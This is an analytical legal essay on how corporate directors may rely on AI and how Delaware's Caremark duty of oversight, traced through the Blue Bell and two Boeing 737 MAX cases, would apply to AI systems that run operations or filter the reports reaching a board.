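Australia has the clearest ruling on what directors must read for themselves. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, sued directors of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres. Centro's 2007 accounts classed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year, and left out guarantees worth US$1.75 billion. Management and the auditors, PwC, had missed the errors, and the directors argued that they were entitled to rely on both.

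Justice John Middleton disagreed. He held that directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others, but they must read and understand the accounts before approving them, and these directors knew enough about the group's debts to have noticed the mistakes. They had all breached their duties, although the non-executives received no fine or ban. A director who read only an AI summary of the accounts would have trouble meeting this standard, because the summary might leave out the table of debts she needed to compare with what she knew.

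Justice Michael Lee applied the same principles in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI. The case concerned money laundering risks at the casino company Star Entertainment, and Lee's comments on AI did not affect the outcome. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the directors' argument that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when some papers arrived minutes beforehand. Lee replied that a board can control the information it receives. He accepted that "principled and transparent" use of technology might reduce some of the overload, and advised boards to adopt formal policies instead of tolerating informal use.

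AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* quotes the judge as saying that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". *AI and board reporting*, by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), interprets the ruling as allowing directors to use AI to sharpen their thinking but not to replace it. The law firm Maddocks notes that Australia has no specific rules on AI summaries of board papers, so the judge's remarks and the AICD's advice are the main guidance.

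Australian statutes protect reliance less generously than Delaware's section 141(e) does. Someone in a listed category must have given or prepared the information or advice, and the director must make an "independent assessment" of it. Bell asks how she could independently assess an AI's answer if nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it. He also considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use the Australian business judgment rule, because the rule requires her to hold a rational belief of her own. Under current authority she must prove that she meets the rule's conditions, whereas in Delaware the shareholder must rebut a presumption. A director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could therefore have a defence in Delaware but not in Australia.

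In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out a test for when managers may rely on expert advice. The case concerned the internet company ISION, whose managers had relied on lawyers over an unlawful share issue. Under the test, managers who lack the expertise to judge a legal question must consult an independent professional qualified in the subject, give that adviser a full account of the facts and the necessary documents, and then check carefully whether the advice is plausible.

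An AI system is not a member of a profession, so it fails the first condition as the court worded it. It might not be independent either if management wrote its instructions. The plausibility check is easier to apply to a machine than Australia's independent assessment, because the manager can satisfy herself that the answer takes account of all the facts she supplied, contains no contradictions and deals with the question she asked, without repeating the expert's analysis. Anyone who reads the answer carefully can do this without knowing how the model works.

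### A duty to consult AI

Some scholars also expect the law to push directors towards using AI. Floris Mertens, a legal scholar at Ghent University, thinks the duty to be well informed might evolve into a duty to rely on AI's output when a decision depends on data analysis (Board Agenda, 2023). Möslein makes a similar prediction about AI forecasts. Patrick O'Malley, quoted by Bell, thinks the business judgment rule's protection will increasingly depend on whether directors used every AI tool that could have added something. In *The Duty of Supervision in the Age of Generative AI*, Tiano, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) warn that directors who fail to take advantage of the technology risk personal liability.

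In Delaware this warning is exaggerated. Directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them, and AI makes more information available at little cost. But Chancellor Allen wrote in *RJR Nabisco* (1989) that how much information a board should gather is itself a business judgment, and Laster took the same view in the Market Basket case. A shareholder would have to show that doing without AI was grossly negligent. The argument might succeed in an extreme case, such as when a board approved a huge merger without running a cheap check that every comparable company ran. No Delaware court has recognised a general duty to use AI.

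Australian law gives the idea somewhat more support, because it holds directors to a standard of reasonable care, and what is reasonable changes with the tools people ordinarily use. Bell suggests that directors facing a decision that involves large volumes of data may benefit from asking whether they have consulted suitable AI programs to check their own view. He thinks requiring boards to search everything available goes too far, and that the main question is whether they have enough reliable information to decide.

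*Bekier* shows how such a duty might arise. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* reports that the court found against the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer but cleared all seven non-executive directors. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the non-executives were entitled to expect the two executives to tell them about serious risks. Some of the relevant information was in the board papers, but sometimes only in an appendix. An AI tool that searches board papers for anomalies might have found it. A director who saw such a warning could no longer rely on the fact that management had not raised the risk. Once these tools are common, a judge may also ask a director who did not use one why she did not read the appendix.

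New Zealand's Law Commission is due to report on directors' duties in 2027, and the law firm Simpson Grierson expects the Commission's work to cover AI. If any country adopts a duty to consult AI, directors will remain free to reject the AI's advice, but doing so may feel dangerous. If the freight company's system advises against buying the rival, and the board buys it anyway and the purchase fails, the shareholders' lawyers will quote that advice in their first filing. If the board had instead followed a recommendation to buy and lost the same amount, the directors could have cited the recommendation in their defence. Delaware's business judgment rule should protect an honest and informed board in both cases, but a director who worries about her reputation will find it easier to follow the system's advice.

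## The duty of oversight from Caremark to the two Boeing cases

The rules on delegation and reliance apply when directors make a decision or hand one over. But many corporate disasters start with something nobody put before the board, such as a dirty factory or a dangerous shortcut on an assembly line. Delaware law deals with these cases through the duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to the board, and they must not ignore its warnings.

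### Caremark and Stone

The duty takes its other name from Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after the US government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. The directors paid nothing in the settlement, and the company only promised to supervise its staff more closely. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, who also wrote the Court of Chancery's opinion in *Grimes*, approved the settlement because he thought the shareholders would probably have lost.

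In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court had let directors trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. Allen nevertheless thought a board must try, even without such cause, to make sure that information about the company's compliance with the law reaches it. But directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Ervine (2026) quotes the line in *Duty of Oversight* as still a fair warning to plaintiffs.

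The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors breach the duty if they fail entirely to set up a system for reporting to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, usually by ignoring its warnings. The defendants were directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. They won because the bank had a compliance programme and the board had received reports on it. The programme's failure did not show that the directors had neglected it.

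*Stone* also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, so exculpation clauses do not protect directors who breach it. But shareholders must show bad faith, which means showing that a director knew she was not doing her job. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, stresses that even gross negligence is not enough. A board that is merely careless is therefore not liable here, just as it is not liable under an exculpation clause.

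### Ice cream and the risks a board must watch

For years after *Stone*, courts almost always dismissed oversight claims before any evidence came out, as Yim, Cohen and Weiden note in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that these claims could survive a motion to dismiss. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers. In early 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its plants, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce.

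According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and had not instructed management to report problems to it. Managers had received worrying inspection results for years and, as far as the minutes showed, had not passed them on to the board. Blue Bell replied that it followed the food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that this defence failed because nominal compliance with regulations did not imply that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety.

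The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Directors have wide discretion over how they monitor such a risk, but they have to try. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* treats the ruling as a warning to food and drink companies, but the idea applies more widely. Road safety, for example, would be mission critical for a freight company, whether a person or an AI system plans the routes.

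In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's, Laster held that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that an officer's duty usually covers only the part of the company they run, and that officers must report serious problems upwards. This closes a gap, since a board can hardly monitor problems that its officers keep from it.

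A few weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem. He held that the business judgment rule normally protects directors' choice of how to respond to a red flag. This reasoning later helped Boeing's directors a great deal.

### The 737 MAX crashes

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor had caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Shareholders brought a derivative suit against Boeing's directors and officers.

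Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Its audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on finance. Management sometimes mentioned safety, but it chose when and what to say. After the Lion Air crash, the directors waited more than three weeks before holding a call about it, and attendance was optional. The shareholders alleged that the board treated the crash as a publicity problem and did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft until there was a second crash.

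On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the case against the directors go ahead. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that she allowed both kinds of claim to proceed. Before the Lion Air crash, the directors had allegedly failed to set up any system for overseeing safety. Between the crashes, they had allegedly ignored red flags about the aircraft. The Lion Air crash was itself a clear warning, because it killed everyone on board a new type of aircraft.

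Directors rarely admit that they knew they were neglecting their duties, so a judge has to infer it. Zurn relied partly on press interviews in which David Calhoun, then the board's lead director, described oversight of safety that did not appear in the board's records. In *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification*, the Boeing directors objected that Zurn had only a partial record, without complete transcripts of what Calhoun had said. They were confident that the full record would help them, but the parties settled that November before any court tested this.

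The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million under the settlement, and no director paid anything personally. The D&O Diary, which Ervine cites, counted it among the largest settlements ever of a derivative suit. Boeing recovered about a tenth of what it had agreed to pay in January 2021, which was a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation.

The reforms may have mattered more than the money. Zurn (2026) lists the main ones in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing created a board committee of independent directors on aerospace safety, and a new safety organisation that reported to it. The company promised to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and it separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair. It also committed management to reporting regularly on safety to the board and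 the new committee.

Lawyers drew varying lessons from the case for other boards. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) advised directors to oversee critical risks and suggested that documenting their efforts was perhaps even more important for litigation.

### Teligent, Regions Bank and Meta

Two rulings in 2025 showed that oversight claims could still succeed at an early stage. One concerned Teligent, a drug company that went bankrupt. For a long period, it allegedly had no board committee responsible for compliance with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and no formal procedure for telling the board about problems, so managers decided whether and when to report them. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery did not consider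 this an oversight system and let the claim against the directors proceed.

Teligent's directors had seen some of the FDA's warning letters, but the court dismissed the claim that they had ignored red flags, because nobody seemed to have told them how serious the letters were. Poor reporting can support a claim that directors failed to set up proper oversight, but it also makes it harder to show that they knew about a problem and chose to ignore it.

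The court also let claims proceed against Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer, who were responsible for FDA compliance and allegedly failed to report known problems to the board. It dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include FDA compliance.

An administrator appointed after Teligent's bankruptcy brought this case for the company itself. The administrator therefore did not have to show that a demand on the board would be futile, and the court applied a more lenient standard to the complaint. Shareholders of a solvent company would have found the same case harder to bring.

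In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), Chancellor McCormick allowed a claim against the directors of Regions Bank over illegal overdraft fees. Courts had tended to treat complaints by former executives as mere accusations, but McCormick counted one such complaint about the fees as a red flag. She also held that several warnings could together amount to red flags even if none did alone. According to Yim and colleagues, the directors did not ignore the warnings but took a year and a half to end the practice while they looked for a way to replace the revenue.

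That delay seems to have been decisive, because the board had apparently put profit ahead of obeying the law. The directors would have had a much stronger defense if the board's lawyers had needed 18 months to work out which fees were illegal.

A third case, against Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further than any of these, reaching trial on 16 July 2025. Shareholders sought $8 billion from its directors and officers, including Mark Zuckerberg, over failures to protect users' privacy. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks this may have been the first oversight claim involving a public company director to go to trial in Delaware. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg gave evidence, and later agreed on a sum of $190 million.

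Over almost 30 years, Delaware judges decided most Caremark claims on written filings, without hearing directors testify about what they had read and understood.

### A door plug at 15,000 feet

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

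Investigators found that the plug's four bolts were missing. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that made about 70% of each 737 MAX, had delivered the aircraft's body with defective rivets. Boeing's workers took out the bolts to reach the rivets, replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody working on it that day had experience with door plugs. The workers made no record of removing the bolts, and nobody carried out a quality inspection afterwards.

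The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit listed 97 alleged breaches of the rules. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement with prosecutors, and the company agreed to plead guilty to a felony. A federal judge rejected that deal, partly because he could not tell what Boeing had done to break the 2021 agreement. In May 2025 Boeing instead made a new agreement with prosecutors that required it to pay a further $444.5 million to the families of people who died in the two crashes.

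Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their theory that a company should face stricter liability if it commits misconduct, reforms itself and then fails again. The funds had used shareholders' right to inspect company records to get the board's papers, and they filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings found there.

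The papers showed that Boeing's board had heard about many production and safety problems. The company's workforce was new and inexperienced after the pandemic, and management was hiring in what it called the toughest market in decades. Spirit kept sending defective parts, which Boeing had to repair. When work fell behind schedule, the aircraft moved down the assembly line anyway, and staff did the work out of sequence. Workers left tools and debris inside aircraft. Some employees who carried out safety checks reported interference or retaliation, and others certified production steps incorrectly.

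### What counts as a red flag

Zurn, by then a Delaware Supreme Court justice sitting in the Court of Chancery for this case, dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. She found that the board's reports contained at most "yellow flags".

Her opinion gives the fullest recent definition of a red flag. The warning must have reached the directors and pointed to misconduct similar to whatever caused the harm. It must also have shown that the company was breaking the law or heading for disaster, clearly enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. A report about ordinary business risks does not qualify, because directors are entitled to decide which risks to take.

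Because of this distinction between legal and business risk, many of the warnings did not support the claim. Neither a shortage of experienced workers nor a supplier's defective rivet is illegal. Zurn cited earlier cases in which judges feared that liability for business risks would lead them to second-guess directors in hindsight. In one of those cases, from 2022, the judge said that no Delaware court had yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case. A board whose strategy fails is therefore unlikely to be liable under *Caremark* if the strategy was legal, whether a person or an AI system chose it.

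Other warnings did not support the funds' claim because the funds had not linked them to the accident. The board knew about debris, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and alleged retaliation against inspectors. All of these can make aircraft less safe, but the funds did not show that any of them had contributed to the missing bolts.

Under these two conditions, a warning could help the funds only if it concerned a legal risk that had caused the blowout. Oddly, this excluded warnings about inexperienced staff, defective parts from Spirit and extensive repair work, which all contributed to the blowout but were business risks. It also excluded several warnings about breaches of rules, because those breaches had not caused the blowout.

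The best candidate for a red flag concerned records of removed parts. FAA rules require manufacturers to keep them, and Boeing's workers had made none when they took out the bolts. In 2022 and 2023 the board's papers reported that Boeing had received letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA. The funds argued that some of these concerned removal records. Zurn replied that the funds had not shown the directors knew what the notices were about, so they had not shown that the board was warned about the records.

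That leaves a gap in the law. A director could have asked what the regulator's notices concerned, and it was arguably her job to ask, but failing to ask is at most careless unless she suspected the answer. The funds could not easily blame the reporting system either, because a system that produced 95 pages of alleged warnings had plainly not failed completely. Vague reports ended up protecting Boeing's board because the rest of its system was elaborate, whereas they hurt Teligent's directors because that company had little else in place.

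The hardest issue to decide was "stamping", which means certifying that a production step is complete and correct. Boeing's 2022 and 2023 compliance reports listed it as part of a high-priority risk. The 2023 report also recorded that the number of violations had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Unlike a shortage of welders, this was a failure to follow rules, and it had continued for three years.

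Zurn noted that the directors had also read that management had studied the causes, found that many employees misunderstood the process, and introduced new training, simpler instructions and better tracking. She concluded that the board had learned of a continuing risk that managers were working to reduce, and that nothing in the reports called for the board itself to step in.

This is a reasonable conclusion about bad faith, because directors who are told that a remedy is under way have not obviously decided to neglect their duties. It also shows that the duty has little to do with results. A board can accept a revised plan from management after an earlier one has failed and still be safe from liability. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, describe the board's response to the reported risks as an exercise of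 business judgment, and a court will not ask whether that response worked.

Yim and colleagues think the ruling gives boards more deference than other recent decisions did. In the Regions Bank case, McCormick had considered several warnings together, whereas Zurn considered Boeing's in groups and found a reason to reject each group. But the facts also differed, because Regions Bank's directors had allegedly chosen to keep an illegal source of income for longer, and nobody showed that Boeing's directors had made such a choice.

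### Production targets and the rest of the case

The pension funds argued that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modeled this argument on *Massey Energy* (2011), in which a coal company's chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws and put miners at risk to save money. Directors who knowingly have their company break the law for profit act in the most serious kind of bad faith.

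Zurn called this argument half-hearted. The funds had not claimed that the targets themselves were illegal, and the evidence suggested that Boeing adjusted them when problems arose. In December 2022, for example, management warned the board about staffing, quality, suppliers and the condition of the company's factories, and in the same presentation pushed back the target dates for 737 MAX production by several months.

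The funds' last argument relied on a federal lawsuit in Virginia, where the court had refused to dismiss claims that Boeing's directors were responsible for misleading statements about safety. The funds said that directors who might be liable in that case could not judge the oversight claims impartially. Zurn disagreed because the federal claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about its oversight, not the oversight itself. A board can therefore be safe from a *Caremark* claim and still be sued for overstating how well it monitors safety.

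Since most of the directors faced no substantial likelihood of liability, the board kept control of the company's claims, including those against the officers. The officers' duty that Laster recognised in the McDonald's case is therefore less useful to shareholders than it sounds, because the board decides whether to sue its own executives unless shareholders can first disqualify at least half the directors.

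Zurn dismissed the case with prejudice, so the funds cannot file it again. AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported that it was not immediately clear whether they could appeal. No appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

### Why one Boeing board lost and the other won

The same judge decided both motions and applied the same standard of bad faith, but the board's behaviour had changed, largely because of the first lawsuit.

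Shareholders suing over the crashes could point to the board's lack of a safety committee and regular safety reports. By the time of the blowout, Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting. The aerospace safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the rules required directors to hear of serious incidents within about a day. The pension funds therefore could not argue that Boeing had no reporting system, and had to show that the directors had consciously ignored the information they received. This is much harder to prove when the documents containing the warnings also describe the response.

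The directors also responded faster to the blowout than to the Lion Air crash, after which the board had taken weeks to hold an optional call. The committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more in the following week. On 18 January some of its members joined an inspection of the factory that had built the aircraft.

The later board also had not received any single warning comparable to a crash. After the Lion Air disaster, the earlier directors had reason to think that something might be terribly wrong with one model of aircraft, and they allegedly failed by letting it keep flying. Before the door plug came off, the later directors had many reports of moderate problems, all of which a large manufacturer might have. Yim and colleagues also mention that the blowout caused only minor injuries. Zurn's test for bad faith does not depend on the number of victims, but it would be surprising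 if 346 deaths had no effect on how closely a court examined a board.

Debevoise concludes that a repeated failure does not lower the standard for bad faith, even at a company with Boeing's history. This was probably the most important issue for other companies. Under a theory of stricter liability for repeat offenders, a board that settled one case and reformed itself would have been more exposed in the next, but after the 2026 ruling those reforms protect it.

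### How often oversight claims survive

Law firms broadly agree on the trend in these cases but do not quantify it. Debevoise reports that courts denied "several" motions to dismiss in the two years after *Marchand*, and since 2023 have dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. Wachtell Lipton reports more *Caremark* claims in recent years, but considers liability rare where a company has a monitoring system suited to its main risks. Yim and colleagues think the courts became more receptive to these claims for a time, then returned to their earlier scepticism with the 2026 ruling.

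Even a reliable survival rate would give an incomplete picture. Ervine points out that good records may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue at all. The count would then omit both well-run boards and badly run ones that keep good minutes. Settlements are also hard to interpret, because insurers may pay to end a weak case once it has survived a motion to dismiss.

Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) links the ruling's importance to other states' efforts to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. A stricter ruling would have supported that argument, but this does not mean that Zurn decided the case because of the recent competition between states. Most of the precedents she cited predate it.

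### Attention or minutes

The duty of oversight in these cases can be read as requiring human directors to pay real attention to the risks that could kill people or ruin the company, or as rewarding boards for creating committees and keeping good minutes.

The history of Boeing's board gives the first reading some support. Shareholders sued because directors had left safety to management, and the settlement gave the board a specialist committee, relevant expertise and regular reports. Directors then spent many hours on safety, which they had previously neglected, and some visited the factory. The Teligent ruling also supports this reading, because under it managers may not decide for themselves whether the board hears about a critical risk. Someone on the board must routinely receive the information, and a director who hears about defective parts at every meeting will find it hard to claim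 later that she didn't know about them.

But courts can verify that a board followed a routine more easily than they can verify that its directors paid attention. At the motion to dismiss, which decides most of these cases, a judge has the complaint and the board's documents. In the first Boeing case, the court treated the absence of safety from the minutes as evidence that the board had not discussed it. In the second, the minutes and presentations showed reports and responses, and Zurn had no reason to doubt them. A director who skimmed the papers for all 23 committee meetings would have looked the same to her as one who studied every page.

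Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that defended Boeing's directors, recommends clear mandates for committees and written records of how a board investigates and follows up problems, in a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Debevoise, another law firm, suggests recording the diagnosis of each risk, the person responsible and the response. These practices can improve oversight, since recording who is responsible for a problem usually requires the board to choose someone. But a less conscientious board could use the same advice to produce the right documents without improving its oversight.

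In 2025 Delaware made formal board documents even more important by narrowing shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders now mostly see formal materials such as minutes and board presentations. Informal emails, in which a director might admit that she had not read a report or did not believe management's explanation, are harder to get. The change is therefore most likely to benefit boards whose formal records look better than their conduct.

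On this evidence, the duty is effective at getting a critical risk onto the board's agenda but much less effective at making directors deal with it well. Getting it onto the agenda still has value, since Blue Bell's directors might have asked about listeria if anyone had been obliged to tell them about it. Boeing's directors read in two successive annual reports that workers were certifying steps incorrectly, but the law required only that they honestly believe management was addressing the problem.

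## What the duty of oversight asks when AI does the work

No Delaware court has yet decided an oversight claim about AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted this in May 2026 in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, as did lawyers at Akerman in June in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, and no such ruling had been reported by early December. Directors must therefore rely on earlier oversight cases about ice cream, drugs and aircraft. Those cases are a fairly good guide when AI runs part of the business and people report on it to the board, but they help much less when the board depends on AI to find out what is going wrong.

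### When AI becomes mission critical

Most uses of AI are too minor to need a board's attention. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, suggests asking whether the system materially affects a risk at the core of the company's business or legal obligations, not just whether it could produce something harmful. On this test, software that looks for money laundering is mission critical to a bank, as is software that moderates posts to a social media company. Meson adds AI that makes credit decisions, underwrites insurance, screens job applicants or handles sensitive data on a large scale. Hiring is the doubtful example, because a court could easily decide that it is not central to a business such as making cement, even though a biased screening tool there may well break the law.

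For the freight company, an AI agent that plans routes and drivers' shifts would be mission critical, because tired drivers can cause fatal crashes. The board would need its own regular source of information about the agent. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) says this usually involves a manager who is clearly responsible for the system, regular reports to the board or a committee, periodic reviews of how well the system works, and a way for staff to escalate serious anomalies. Directors do not have to understand how the model works, but they need figures that could reveal problems, such as crashes, breaches of the limits on driving hours, and how often human dispatchers overrule the agent. A report on fuel savings and punctual deliveries would reveal very little about such problems.

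Officers have to do more than sign documents. Meson argues that a general counsel cannot satisfy the duty of oversight by approving a supplier's contract and then ignoring what the supplier does, and that a chief compliance officer cannot certify that a monitoring programme exists without checking that it works.

Buying the system does not transfer the responsibility to the vendor either. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee. Regulators also pursue the company that uses the system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a supplier's facial recognition software that Rite Aid had not properly tested or monitored.

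Meson goes too far, though, in arguing that directors are exposed to personal liability before anyone starts using the tool. A board that approves an important AI purchase as routine may be careless, but to hold the directors liable, shareholders would have to show that they knew they were neglecting their duty.

A general warning that the agent sometimes makes mistakes would not count as a red flag under the test in the 2026 Boeing ruling. A report that the agent had repeatedly scheduled drivers beyond the legal limit, and that they had driven those shifts, would come much closer. If the report added that the supplier was working on a fix, the directors would argue that Boeing's board had also been allowed to wait for management to fix the problem.

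Unlike Boeing, which could not retrain thousands of workers overnight, the freight company could switch the agent off and go back to human dispatchers, at least while it still employs some. If the board let the agent keep producing illegal schedules because doing so saved money, the case would look more like the one about Regions Bank's overdraft fees.

### Unsafe but lawful

Suppose instead that the agent stays within every limit on driving hours but gives drivers such irregular shifts that crashes rise by a fifth. Management reports this to the board, and the directors decide that the savings are worth it. People hurt in the crashes could sue the company, but an oversight claim against the directors would probably fail, because the schedules are legal and directors may take business risks. Such a claim could succeed if the danger were so extreme and obvious that carrying on implied bad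 faith, but no court has said how extreme it must be.

*Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin, points out that companies have no legal baseline for governing AI. By contrast, listed companies must have an audit committee of independent directors with a written charter, so a board with such a committee can be fairly sure that it has not completely failed to oversee the accounts. Akin concludes that directors cannot be wholly confident they have done enough to oversee AI. That is true, but the lack of rules also protects directors, because shareholders have fewer legal violations to point to. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, and government inspectors produced many of the warnings in those cases.

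Some laws already govern how companies use AI. Laws against discrimination apply to a lender's model as they do to its staff, and in July 2025 a student loan company settled with the Massachusetts attorney general over AI underwriting that had disadvantaged applicants by race and immigration status. A Texas AI statute, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, such as the voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Meson calls the NIST framework mandatory in effect, though he accepts that courts have not yet built up a body of decisions citing it. A company that ignored it might look negligent, but ignoring voluntary guidance is not illegal and would not by itself show bad faith.

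The duty of oversight's reach into a company's use of AI therefore depends a good deal on what legislators prohibit. If a state banned schedules as irregular as the freight company's, directors who knowingly kept using them would breach their duty of loyalty. Without such a ban, the decision to keep using them is probably a business judgment.

### The suits against Alphabet and Apple

Two pending shareholder suits concern the legal side of this line. On 11 November 2026 Phil Rosen, a shareholder of Google's parent, Alphabet, brought a derivative suit in a federal court in California against 13 directors and executives, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Rosen accuses them of adopting an "unlawful business strategy" of training AI on copyrighted books, images and music and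 on recordings of people's voices. He also alleges that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board oversees copyright and privacy. Alphabet had not responded by the end of November, and no court has tested the allegations.

Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar case from August, also in a California federal court. The suit accuses Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI.

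Both suits concern how people chose to build the AI systems, not a board that lost track of what a system was doing. They resemble the *Massey Energy* claim that a company's leaders broke the law for profit. Much will depend on what the directors believed. If lawyers had advised them that training on copyrighted works was probably legal, the directors could argue that they took a legal risk in good faith and did not knowingly break the law.

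Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint also relies on a "tidal wave of litigation" as a warning to the board. Unlike many of the warnings in the Boeing case, those lawsuits concern the same conduct. But a lawsuit is an accusation that a board may honestly contest. Since Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, the California court would apply Delaware's law on directors' duties, so even this case could produce a useful ruling, though it would offer little guidance on AI agents that act on their own.

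### When AI decides what the board sees

Companies also use AI to monitor compliance, look for unusual transactions and filter internal complaints. Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI used this way differs from earlier office technology, which mostly moved information faster, because it helps determine which risks anyone notices.

Suppose the freight company uses a second AI system to read drivers' complaints and write the board's monthly safety report. After an update, the system starts classifying brake complaints as routine maintenance. For eight months the report does not mention brakes, and then a lorry's brakes fail and three people die.

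The directors had a reporting system, so they did not completely fail to set one up, and they ignored no warnings because they received none. Their position is similar to that of AmSouth's directors in *Stone v. Ritter*, who won even though the bank's compliance programme had failed. Matera accepts the point about warnings: "A board cannot consciously disregard a signal that never appears."

A human compliance department can also miss things, but when people filter the complaints, someone has usually read them and may have told a manager or written an email. Shareholders can then argue that an officer knew and kept quiet. In the freight company's case, perhaps nobody knew except the drivers, each of whom had reported one lorry and assumed that someone was dealing with it. Shareholders would then have almost no basis for alleging conscious disregard, which a breach of the duty requires. Bongiorno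 and colleagues add that opaque AI systems complicate internal monitoring, since it can be hard to tell why a model behaved as it did.

Matera argues that a court should look at how the board treated the monitoring system. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have it validated and reviewed. If they adopt it for a critical risk, rely on it entirely and never check again whether it works, that failure can itself be evidence of bad faith. He also describes "second-order red flags", signs that the monitor is broken. Its performance may decline, or its number of alerts may stay oddly steady or fall for no clear reason. Its results may also conflict with outside evidence, such as a regulator's inquiry or a whistleblower's complaint. At the freight company, one such sign would have been reported brake problems dropping to zero while the garage kept billing for brake repairs.

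Validation has to include the cases the system did not flag. Suppose the system reads 100,000 complaints in a year and marks 200 as serious. If staff check only those 200, they will learn how many were false alarms, but nothing about what the system missed. If they also read 1,000 of the other 99,800, chosen at random, and find five serious ones, the system has probably missed about 500. Directors could order this check without knowing anything about machine learning, and it would cost very little.

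In court, Matera's argument should work against a board that never asked about the system, since that board would look rather like Blue Bell's. It would be much weaker against directors who had once seen a slide saying that the supplier had tested the software, because they would have made some effort, even if an inadequate one. Second-order red flags would also have to meet the Boeing standard, which even the regulator's notices to Boeing did not meet. A drop in a model's detection rate, reported in an appendix, would be easier to overlook than a letter from the Federal Aviation Administration.

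Matera also overstates how much *Stone* supports his argument. He says liability in that case depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the directors were not liable. Still, his approach gives shareholders something specific to look for in the company's records. If no validation report exists, they can ask why the board never requested one.

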